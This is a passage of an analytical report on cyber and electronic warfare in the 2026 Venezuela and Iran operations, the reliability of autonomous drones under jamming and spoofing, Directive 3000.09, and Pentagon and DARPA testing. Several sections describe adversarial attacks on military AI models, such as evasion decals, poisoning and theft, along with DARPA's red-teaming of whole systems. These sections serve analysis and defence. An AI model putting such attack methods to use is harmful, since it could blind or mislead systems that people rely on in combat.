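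Officials have since confirmed a little more. In April, General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told senators that its staff had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" with the mission (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that cyber operations built the intelligence picture used to find Maduro (quoted in Matishak, 2026, *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*). Neither official identified a Venezuelan system that a cyberattack disabled.

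Caine confirmed that Navy EA-18G Growlers, aircraft built for electronic jamming, took part. A Space Force sergeant also jammed satellites to protect the raiding force, according to *The Space Force Showed Us Its Weapons Used in Iran and Venezuela* (Holliday, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report made with the service's cooperation. A general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* said the Joint Staff had spent the previous six months developing a "nonkinetic effects cell" to fit cyber, electronic and similar methods into one plan.

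The best-known claim about the raid, that hackers blacked out Caracas, is also the weakest. President Trump said the lights went out because of "a certain expertise that we have", and the New York Times reported that Cyber Command had attacked the grid. But videos and photographs showed serious damage at three or more substations, including what looked like large-calibre bullet holes. In *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, grid specialists told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the outages. One of them, Patrick Miller, questioned why attackers would need cyber if they were going to shoot up the substations.

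The length of the outages also suggests physical damage. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that the few areas that lost power were without it for a couple of hours, whereas a purely digital attack might have been over in minutes. Hackers may still have switched something off shortly before the shooting began, but their contribution would be very hard to separate from the effects of damaged substations and a grid that had been failing for years. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* makes the same point about Venezuela's air defences, which may have been in such poor condition that disabling them took less effort than the reports suggest.

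### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, eight weeks after the Venezuelan raid. Two days later Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command had been among the "first movers". He claimed that coordinated space and cyber operations had disrupted communications and sensors across the region and left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively", according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026).

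As Breaking Defense noted, Caine gave no details of what Cyber Command did. The strongest version of the claim is also hard to reconcile with Iran's subsequent retaliatory strikes on US bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Iran's communications may have failed for only a few hours, or its commanders may have given the orders in advance.

The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is the clearest reported example of combined methods. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, the CIA passed on a human source's information about where he would be, and Israel already had access to Iranian traffic and security cameras. Someone also disrupted mobile phone towers near him to keep a warning from reaching his guards. Gaining access to the cameras was a cyber operation, but the towers could have been hacked or jammed.

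US forces also brought satellite jammers to the war. The sergeant who had jammed satellites during the Venezuelan raid got 72 hours to pack the equipment and leave for the Middle East. The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force weapons reportedly played key role against Venezuela, Iran*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that Iran repeatedly targeted American satellite terminals. Since space operations include jamming, Caine's phrase "coordinated space and cyber operations" probably covers both jamming and cyber attacks, but he did not say so.

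### The case against cyber operations in war

Sceptics doubt that cyber operations add much once the shooting starts, partly because they take so long to prepare. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that the planners of the Venezuelan raid probably needed months to find cyber targets and days to prepare physical ones. Hackers have to get into a network, work out what it controls and stay hidden until they are ordered to act, whereas bombing a building mainly requires knowing where it is.

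Cyber effects are also harder to control and confirm. RUSI calls them notoriously difficult to scale and calibrate, and argues that if an operation is already under way, bombing gives a certainty that is hard to achieve with a cyberattack. A pilot can photograph a collapsed radar, but if a hacked radar goes quiet, its crew may have switched it off to avoid being found, and it could come back on while helicopters are overhead. A cyberattack may also reveal the attacker's access to the enemy, who can then close it.

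Ukraine is the largest test of the sceptics' view. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Bateman (2022) concludes that Russia's cyber operations apparently had little military impact. He attributes this partly to general features of cyberspace and war, but also to Russia's limitations, Ukraine's defences and the help Ukraine received. A more capable attacker facing a weaker defender might therefore do better, as the United States perhaps did in Venezuela. After more than a year and a half of fighting, the American research organisation CNA (2023) found that experts still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

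Bateman told SC Media that calling cyberspace a "domain" misleads leaders who take it to mean that cyberspace is as consequential as land, sea or air. Stone (2026) makes a similar complaint about jamming in *You cannot jam your way to space superiority*, arguing that it disrupts an enemy without destroying anything and that the enemy can change frequencies or switch to other sensors. Stone is arguing for buying more destructive weapons, but the drone war in Ukraine supports the claim that enemies adapt.

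Sceptics have good reason to say that cyber operations seldom decide a battle, but such operations can still help. In the invented example above, jamming alone fails one time in ten, and adding a mediocre cyberattack cuts that to one in 25. A commander sending helicopters towards a radar would want that improvement even if the jamming contributed more than the cyberattack. The advantage is probably greatest in a short raid, where confusing the enemy for an hour may be enough, and smaller in a war that lasts years.

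### Would radio delivery or AI tools make it faster?

American officials are more confident than the sceptics. William Hartman, the acting head of Cyber Command, said in January 2026 that the military now treats a cyber capability "just like we would a kinetic capability", according to Defense One (2026). He was promoting reforms to the command at the time.

One reply to the sceptics is that hackers who can send harmful data straight to an antenna no longer need months inside a wired network. An aircraft can also transmit at the moment the commander chooses. But the attacker still has to learn how the receiver's software handles data, which may be the slowest part of the work. Pentagon testers found that relatively simple RF-enabled attacks could disrupt missions, but they were testing American equipment, which they could study far more easily than an enemy could.

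The four operations give little support to this reply. Syria is the only one where a network attack by radio has been specifically and publicly claimed, and that claim is unconfirmed. The Viasat attacker got in through a remote-access device on the ground. Officials have not said how the cyber effects in Venezuela and Iran reached their targets.

Automated tools are a stronger argument, because AI has become much better at finding software flaws. Ellis says AI gives the CIA's cyber operations speed and scale that would otherwise be "unimaginable", and Rudd reports that many of Cyber Command's AI pilot projects already affect operations. Neither says that AI shortened the preparation for a particular attack. Finding a flaw is also only part of the preparation. An AI tool can search a copy of an air defence system's code in hours, but getting that copy may still require a spy or a captured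 radar.

The two American operations, eight weeks apart, illustrate why a jammer is easier to reuse than access to a network. The satellite jammer could move to the next war within days because it needed only a new set of signals to jam, whereas access to a Venezuelan network would have been useless in Iran. Israel had gained access to the cameras there before the war. Public evidence suggests that cyber operations in war still normally involve long preparation. However, these cases are a poor test of the newest tools, because the most recent began in February 2026 and AI has improved a great deal since.

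### Has anyone attacked military AI in combat?

There is very little public evidence that anyone has deliberately attacked an AI model in combat. Jammers affect AI-guided drones in Ukraine every day, but they attack the drones' radio links and satellite navigation. Kunertova's list of likely attacks records what experts expect rather than what armies have done.

The best public candidate for an evasion attack is Russia's use of car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, seen in satellite images in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. If Russia put them there for that reason, it was deliberately trying to stop a machine from recognising a target. But the tyres may have been aimed at missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored picture and have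 no trained model, and other observers thought they were meant to protect the aircraft from small explosives.

The lack of other cases could mean that such attacks are secret or rare. Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of known poisoning and theft cases. The owner of a poisoned model may find no sign of the attack, and an owner who does find one has good reason to keep quiet, because the attacker would learn from an admission that the attack worked. Attackers also have reason to keep quiet, because they want to protect their access. If NATO followed Kunertova's recommendation to make its sensitive AI systems as opaque to enemies as it can, it would publish little about attacks on them.

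Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of reported attacks that work by changing how a vehicle looks. Soldiers and drones in Ukraine film vehicles constantly, and both sides post the footage, which shows plenty of nets and metal cages. If armies were regularly painting vehicles with patterns designed to fool a detector, someone would probably have noticed. The tyres are still the standard example, which suggests that these attacks are rare or that ordinary camouflage works well enough.

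The campaigns in Venezuela and Iran are also consistent with attacks on AI being rare. Lawfare describes a shift in the United States towards publicly acknowledging cyber operations, and officials claimed credit for both campaigns within days, but none claimed to have attacked an enemy's AI. This is only weak evidence, because they named hardly any targets, but there is also no public sign that either country's air defences depended on a model worth attacking. A commander who can jam or bomb a radar can usually get the same result more easily that way than by corrupting the software that interprets its signals.

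The United States has far more military AI for an enemy to attack. Rudd told senators that state-sponsored hackers are probing American weapon systems, but did not say whether the hackers have tried to reach the AI inside those systems.

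## How reliable are networked autonomous platforms under attack?

Suppose the manufacturer advertises that the notional drone completes 95 of every 100 flights. If that figure comes from peacetime flying, it covers engine faults, bad weather and operators' mistakes, but not enemy attacks. A commander who sends 100 of these drones over a defended area can't count on getting 95 back, because the losses could be much heavier and could come all at once.

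### Why peacetime figures mislead

Ordinary faults occur at random times, so most of them happen when they do little harm. Suppose a drone's flights last five hours, and its control link fails for one minute on one flight in ten. If only one of those 300 minutes is critical, perhaps because the drone is passing over a column of tanks, the link will fail during that minute on about one flight in 3,000.

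An enemy with a jammer beside the tanks can make the link fail for the critical minute of every flight. The link's average availability would still be 99.7 per cent, but headquarters would never receive a live picture of the tanks.

An enemy can also repeat an attack that works. If a worn bearing brings down one drone, the next is no more likely to crash, but an enemy who jams one drone successfully will try it on the next. The Excalibur shells in Ukraine began to miss within weeks because Russia had adapted, not because the shells had got worse.

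Each time an attacker reuses a method, the drone's owner gets another chance to work out what happened and change the software. Reliability under attack therefore rises and falls as the two sides adapt, so a figure measured in spring may be a poor guide by autumn.

### Failures that needed no enemy

Autonomous platforms still fail fairly often without being attacked. In August 2025 Reuters described two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. During a July test off California meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when that vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized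 the support boat. The captain was rescued from the water and declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so the explanation rests on one anonymous source, although Reuters had video of the collision. The Pentagon office that bought the technology later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

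Reuters doesn't report how many hours the boats sailed without trouble, so the two accidents don't give a failure rate. Tests are also supposed to expose faults. But the collision suggests how an attacker might exploit existing faults. An attacker who can stall one boat may not need to steer the others if one of them will run into it anyway.

### When backups fail together

Engineers usually guard against faults by adding spares. Suppose a drone carries two backup navigation units, each with a 0.01 probability of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that both units fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one flight in 10,000.

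The units may share a power supply, a software version or an antenna, however. A common-cause failure is the failure of several units at once because they share a flaw or a dependency. If β is the fraction of each unit's failures that come from a shared cause, the probability that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each of two units has a 0.01 probability of failing and a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the probability that the shared cause disables both is 0.001. The probability that both fail independently is 0.009², or about 0.00008. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for fully independent units. Adding a third unit of the same kind would cut the independent figure to one in a million, but the shared cause would keep the actual probability at about one in a thousand.

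An enemy can make this worse by attacking something both units depend on. The β value of 0.1 describes ordinary faults. If both units depend on satellite navigation and the enemy jams it, every failure from that attack is shared, and the second unit adds no protection against it.

In 2023 a US F-35, a crewed fighter, crashed in South Carolina after an "electrical event" knocked out its radios, transponder, navigation system and helmet display, and the pilot ejected. *What happens if the robot army is defeated?*, a Responsible Statecraft opinion article critical of tightly integrated weapons, suggests that a cyberattack could do the same. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the Marine Corps redacted the cause of the malfunction and an electrical fault doesn't show that hostile code could get in. The accident is still a good example of several instruments failing from one cause.

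The same problem can affect a whole fleet. Suppose a commander has 100 drones, and compare two cases:

- Each drone has its own 5 per cent chance of failing, independent of the rest.
- There is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw, such as a bad update, disables all of them.

The expected loss is five drones in both cases. In the first, the commander will usually lose somewhere between one and ten. In the second, the commander loses none 19 times out of 20, and otherwise loses all 100. If the mission needs at least 80 drones, independent failures will ruin it about once in 50 million attempts, while the shared flaw will ruin it once in 20. (A mission that needs at least 97 drones does better with the shared flaw, succeeding 95 per cent of the time instead of 26.)

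The 5 per cent figure also holds only if nobody is trying to trigger the flaw. An enemy who knows how to trigger it can wait until the drones are needed most and then disable all 100. The 2022 attack on Viasat exploited a similar shared weakness, a single management network that could reach tens of thousands of modems. The drones in this example share a network too, and they also run the same model, install the same updates, and probably use the same processor.

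Kunertova recommends that NATO keep backup systems for passing on information and rehearse using them. These would help against a shared flaw only if they don't have it too. For example, a second radio can take over if the first one's antenna breaks, but if both run the same software, an attack on that software could disable both.

Saltini warns of another way to lose many units, the cascading failure, in which the loss of one puts more strain on the rest. Suppose four relay drones each carry 70 per cent of the traffic they can handle. If one fails, the other three can just manage, at 93 per cent each. If a second fails, the remaining two would each have to carry 140 per cent of their capacity, and messages would start to go missing. An enemy who brings down two relays therefore damages the whole network.

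### What a platform does when it loses contact

Designers have to decide in advance on a platform's fallback mode, which is what it will do if it loses a link, a sensor or confidence in its data. Each of the four basic options offers some protection but also gives the enemy a weakness to exploit.

| Fallback mode | Main advantage | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The owner keeps the drone | Jam the link to end the mission, follow the drone to find its launch site, or falsify its position so that it flies to the wrong place |
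| Land | The drone can't stray far | Jam it over enemy-held ground and collect it, with its model and data |
| Wait | The link may come back | Keep jamming until it runs out of fuel, or shoot it while its path is easy to predict |
| Continue the mission | Jamming the link doesn't stop it | Move the real target, set out decoys or falsify its position, knowing that nobody can correct or recall it |

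An enemy who knows what a drone does when it loses contact can use jamming to control it crudely. If the drones always fly home, one jammer can turn back every drone that comes within range without breaking into their software. The enemy could probably learn how the drones respond by jamming a few and watching where they go.

Returning to base also requires a correct position. Designers should assume that an enemy who jams a link may also falsify satellite navigation signals, whether or not Iran really captured the RQ-170 by jamming and then spoofing it.

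Waiting suits a boat or ground vehicle better than an aircraft, which uses fuel to stay up. But a stationary boat can be an obstacle to the others in its group, as in the accident off California.

The time a platform waits before treating its link as lost matters almost as much as what it does next. If the notional drone turns back after five seconds of silence, a hill or a short burst of jamming can end the mission. If it keeps flying for five minutes at 100 kilometres per hour, it covers more than eight kilometres without supervision.

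A designer could combine the modes. The drone might try its backup link, continue for ten minutes on its inertial sensor, and then return by a different route. An enemy would find this harder to exploit, but the drone's own operators would also find it harder to predict where it was.

### Human control depends on the link

An armed drone resists jamming best by continuing its mission when it loses contact, but this leaves people with the least control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes some weapons that already do this. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 attack drone could pursue a target on their own after losing the data link, if an operator had already selected the target. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their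 flight path and identify targets even after losing the pilot's signal.

In these examples a person made the main choice before the link failed, but that choice can go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour could travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so the drones might have to search a circle of about 310 square kilometres and could encounter anything else inside it. It is unclear whether the commander's approval covers that search, or who would be responsible if the swarm attacked unlawfully.

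The Pentagon's main rules on weapon autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets a person stop an attack.

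A semi-autonomous weapon can still carry out the operator's intent if it loses its link after the operator has selected the target. An operator-supervised weapon needs a link, or an operator close by, for as long as it is active. If an enemy jams the link to a remote one, the weapon is still classified as operator-supervised, but its operator can no longer stop it and must rely on its fallback mode to do so.

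The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend people or vehicles against attack, and in 2023 the Pentagon extended this exemption to networked defences located away from the installation they protect. Operators supervise these defences through the same network that lets them work remotely, so jamming can remove this supervision, one of the safeguards that presumably justified the exemption.

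The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version does not state this rule, but the practical difference may be small. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously, so a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed would normally still need senior approval.

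A drone that keeps attacking after it loses its link would let the enemy decide when human control ends, by switching on a jammer. Stopping the attack when the link is lost avoids this, but then the jammer protects the target. No fallback mode avoids both problems, although a commander can choose different modes for a drone over open sea and one over a town.

### What Directive 3000.09 counts as failure

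The directive's definition of "failure" includes cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as malfunctions, coding errors and human mistakes, so a manufacturer can't call a weapon reliable without accounting for jamming. The directive also requires weapons to work as expected against enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures.

The Pentagon aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive states that this does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets", but it gives no figure for an acceptable level.

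A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. Jamming may block that input, in which case the weapon has to stop. But losing the link alone does not trigger this rule, so an approved autonomous weapon could continue without one as long as it stayed within its limits.

Those limits depend on the weapon's own data. If false satellite signals shift the weapon's calculated position by five kilometres, it may attack outside the permitted area even though its software registers every condition as met. Under the directive, an attack on something the commander did not intend to hit is an "unintended engagement", even if the weapon has no fault.

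Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the Pentagon for cutting a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" from one of the requirements. A Pentagon official said at a briefing that the change was for technical accuracy, because the word "control" had raised questions about its meaning. The cut seems less significant because the remaining text still requires designers to take account of unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Interference arguably covers more than loss of control, since a jammer interferes with a drone without taking it over.

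Human Rights Watch also objected that tests now have to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust, whereas the 2012 version said they would "ensure" it. The new wording is weaker but more realistic, because no test can ensure how a weapon will behave against an enemy who changes tactics afterwards. A more serious gap is that the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms such as the notional reconnaissance drone, even though a false report from that drone could lead a missile crew to fire at the wrong vehicle.

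The rules may also change soon, if they haven't already. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 by early September, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. CSIS adds that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year, which puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

### Attack or malfunction?

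When a drone disappears, its owner may not know whether an enemy caused the loss. Jamming, a broken antenna or a hill can cut a radio link. The best evidence is often in the drone's records, which may have sunk or been captured with it. Even after the drone-boat accidents, when the Navy could examine the boats and question everyone involved, the public explanation came from a single unnamed person.

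Without good evidence of why a drone crashed, people rely on what they already expect. Suppose that near a tense border, faults bring down one flight in 200 and enemy interference brings down one in 1,000. The chance that a given crash was an attack is then one in six, or about 17 per cent. If a crisis begins and the enemy starts to bring down one flight in 50, that chance rises to 80 per cent.

But a staff that merely assumes the enemy has stepped up its attacks will reach the same 80 per cent. If the enemy has changed nothing, the staff will blame it for crashes that mostly result from faults.

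An attack or a shared flaw could make 100 drones fail at once, so the number of failures doesn't show which one was the cause. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and its chief executive had to tell the public that it was not a cyberattack. Disturbance in unrelated equipment is better evidence of interference. For instance, a fault in one manufacturer's receiver could not explain why phones across Kyiv showed their users' location as Peru.

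Both sides can exploit this uncertainty. An attacker can dismiss the damage as a malfunction, and an owner whose drone hits a school can blame enemy spoofing. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course, while Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate. Either explanation is possible for a single drone, which is partly why such claims are hard to disprove, but the number of drones made an accident less plausible.

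Spoofing can also harm people whom neither side meant to attack. If a jamming crew protects a bridge by making an incoming drone miscalculate its position, the drone still comes down somewhere. The crew may not know where, and the people who launched the drone may learn what happened only from the news.

### What drives escalation

Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on an attack's effects on the ground, not on whether the weapon used AI. The choice of target, the physical damage and the number of casualties matter most. By this reasoning, a government would respond to a drone that killed 50 people in much the same way whether a pilot or a model had guided it.

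This too is expert opinion, and people may act differently in a real crisis, but at least one real decision fits her view. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump said afterwards that he had called off a retaliatory strike because it might have killed 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The lack of American casualties seems to have mattered more than the technology.

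Saltini is more worried about AI's part in escalation. She argues that attackers could compromise AI-enabled intelligence systems that inform nuclear commanders, creating a false impression of an imminent attack. She also fears that cascading failures in conventional forces could, in an extreme case, push a state to consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort. She gives no example of either happening.

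The two views can be reconciled because leaders respond to the effects they believe an attack has had or will soon have, and a compromised model can mislead them about both. Kunertova herself expects the speed and opacity of AI to leave more room for error and misjudgement. AI may therefore strongly affect whether leaders learn the facts of an attack in time, even if it has little effect on how they judge the attack once they know those facts.

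Two of Kunertova's recommendations could make that harder. She suggests that NATO delegate authority in advance for when there is very little time to decide, to avoid paralysis. This would help against a real attack, but it would also let a commander respond to a malfunction before engineers had identified it. She also wants NATO to keep its sensitive AI systems opaque to enemies. If a NATO drone then crossed a border because of a software fault, the other side would have less reason to believe it was an accident.

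A simpler danger is that a pilot can't recall a drone that has lost its link. If a ceasefire begins while the drone is on its way to a target, and the drone is programmed to continue its mission without a link, it will attack anyway. The other government may take the attack as a decision to break the agreement.

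## How can these systems be tested and protected?

The Pentagon usually tests a weapon's computers, radios and AI model separately, but an enemy can attack all three during the same flight. Most protections block only one route of attack and add cost, weight or delay, so owners have to choose among them.

### Why passing three tests is not enough

In a cyber test, a red team tries to break into the system and reports the flaws it used. In a spectrum test, engineers increase the jamming until the link or the navigation fails, and record the jamming strength at that point. In an AI test, engineers run the model on images that weren't used to train it and count its mistakes. They may also search for altered images that cause it to make mistakes.

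Suppose the hypothetical drone passes all three tests. The cyber testers kept its main radio on, so they never examined the backup satellite link. In the jamming test, the drone switched to that link, which counted as a pass. The AI test used clear video on a computer that was running nothing else.

In combat, jamming forces the drone to switch to the satellite link, which nobody tried to hack in testing. The drone also loses satellite navigation and starts to navigate by camera, which uses so much of the processor's capacity that the vehicle detector can examine only two frames of a passing tank instead of ten. If detection in each frame is independent, the best decal in the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues would hide the tank about 2 per cent of the time when the detector examines ten frames, and about 48 per cent of the time when it examines two.

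Testing every combination of conditions would take far too long. Ten cyber conditions, ten levels of jamming and ten kinds of scene need 30 set-ups if tested separately, but 1,000 if tested in combination. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in one set-up is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 flights without a failure, so covering all 1,000 set-ups would take about 300,000 flights. They therefore have to pick the combinations an enemy would be likely to try, and simulate many of the rest.

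In early 2025, the Pentagon had no settled way to test the security of AI-enabled military systems. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, Bastian (2025) set out six established phases of cyber testing and said that AI security had no equivalent. Bastian also said that nobody had combined physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks in the way such testing needs.

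Commercial AI testing does little to fill this gap. *RedPhys* (2026) reports that existing red-team benchmarks concentrate on whether a model produces or refuses harmful output, and do not systematically cover attacks on what it perceives. Testing whether a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making does not show whether a drone can recognise a tank under netting. Cyber testers' practices may transfer better. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, treats AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming.

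### What US test ranges lack

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, listed shortages of test equipment in its fiscal 2025 annual report, published in March 2026. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the office asks for more transmitters, of more types, to imitate an advanced enemy's radars and its jammers of GPS and data links. Without enough of them, a drone may pass a test in which the jamming is weaker than what is routine in Ukraine.

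Ranges also need mobile equipment to record every signal in the air during a test. Without that record, engineers may not be able to tell whether the test jammer, another radio on the range or a fault in the drone broke its link. DOT&E wants safe areas where several uncrewed systems can operate together on frequencies set aside for them.

Simulation could replace some live flights, but it also has gaps. Recent programmes for ships' electronic warfare equipment had only two enemy threat models that the intelligence community had validated. DOT&E also wants simulations to include cyber and spectrum effects and to allow for successive attacks. For example, an enemy might jam a drone's link to force it onto a hacked backup.

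Cyber test teams are also short of skilled people. DOT&E says they need more expertise in systems that exchange vital data by radio and in AI-based attack and defence. It also wants more specialists in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems. Although an office that is required to comment on test resources will tend to ask for more of them, these requests are specific and match the weaknesses its testers had reported in earlier years.

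### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The same office, which Congress created in 1983 to give an independent view of whether weapons work, lost most of its staff in 2025. That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Breaking Defense reports that 106 of the 126 were filled at the time.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program, whose testers reported the RF-enabled cyberattacks, fell from 10 posts to 5 and then recovered to 9, while the staff covering land warfare fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

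The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. (Breaking Defense gave 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table shows that it is the number left afterwards.) Staff shortages don't explain the whole drop. According to Military Times, some programmes had finished testing, and others had merged or been cancelled. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

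The staff who stayed told GAO they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and they named electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. A stopped support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They had less space for handling classified material securely. This is a particular problem for testing radio attacks, because most of the detailed results are secret.

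Hegseth wrote in his memo that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025, announcing a wider overhaul of weapons buying, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit. If a radio in Ukraine needs new software every three months, a drone that waits a year for a perfect test may be obsolete when it arrives.

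In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for involving testers earlier and testing in short, repeated rounds, which should find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not addressed any of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

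The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, and much of GAO's evidence comes from staff whose workload had grown. GAO identified a risk but, according to Military Times, did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. That is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts, because independent testing is one of the main ways to find such cases.

Another worry is that the armed services will do more of the testing themselves. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, said the Air Force's own test centre may not "have the clout" to get a problem fixed, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. LaPlante thought the office gained influence from its annual report because Congress and the press read it. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's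 website, according to the letter. Much of the public evidence on radio-delivered cyberattacks comes from those reports.

### DARPA's attempts to harden and attack battlefield AI

DARPA (2019) announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defences that would protect AI models against broad categories of attack. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks chosen in advance. A model trained to resist one printed pattern, for example, might still fail against another.

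DARPA's GARD programme published more tools than most military programmes. *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a dataset of physical patches for testing object detectors, and training material on evaluating defences. It also lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which developers can use to try evasion, poisoning and theft attacks on their own models. Anyone can use these tools, including an enemy, but most of the attacks were already in the research literature.

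DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office as GARD wound down in fiscal 2024. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called GARD's defences state of the art, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). But researchers were still finding new physical attacks on detectors and radar models in 2026.

Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests attacks on whole machines. Bastian, who manages it, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" when an attacker could also exploit the surroundings, sensors, data links or development process. A red team is due to spend nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a small drone, with four experiments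 in each period.

SABER measures the ground vehicle's average speed and how often the drone completes a reconnaissance or strike mission. The red team can jam the drone's control link so that the drone has to rely on its AI, then manipulate what the sensors pick up. An attack that only disables the radio is out of scope, because DARPA wants to study effects on the AI. SABER therefore covers part of the gap between the three kinds of test, but a commander still needs to know what happens when the radio fails and the AI is fooled independently of each other.

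Bastian's presentation gives the red team a score,

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the team learns to prepare the same attack faster and T falls to 0.2, R rises to 2.5.

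That is a 25 per cent improvement, enough to pass the programme's 20 per cent target for the third experiment, although the vehicle is no slower than before. Faster attacks do matter in war. But anyone who wants to know how robust the vehicle is should ask for P separately. (For the drone, the slides list the mission failure rate as the performance under attack, which would lower the score when more missions fail. DARPA presumably means the success rate.)

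Each machine has more than one kind of sensor, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on several of them. DARPA also plans to vary how much the attackers know about the system. Most attackers in the published experiments had a full copy of the model, so this could help show how well attacks work when the attacker knows less.

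BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA has published SABER's design but no results. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, still describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

### Assuming that the intruder is already inside

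A zero-trust design gives each person or program only the access it needs, which would have limited what a thief could open on the US Army's 2025 command prototype. It doesn't stop people from misusing access they are supposed to have, so a contractor hired to label footage can still mislabel it.

Each check takes a little time and computing power, but the harder problem in the field is that the drone may lose contact with the server that grants permission. The notional drone could carry a permission that expires. If the permission lasts an hour, jamming can lock the drone out of its own data halfway through a five-hour flight by blocking renewal, but a week-long permission gives whoever captures the drone up to a week to use it.

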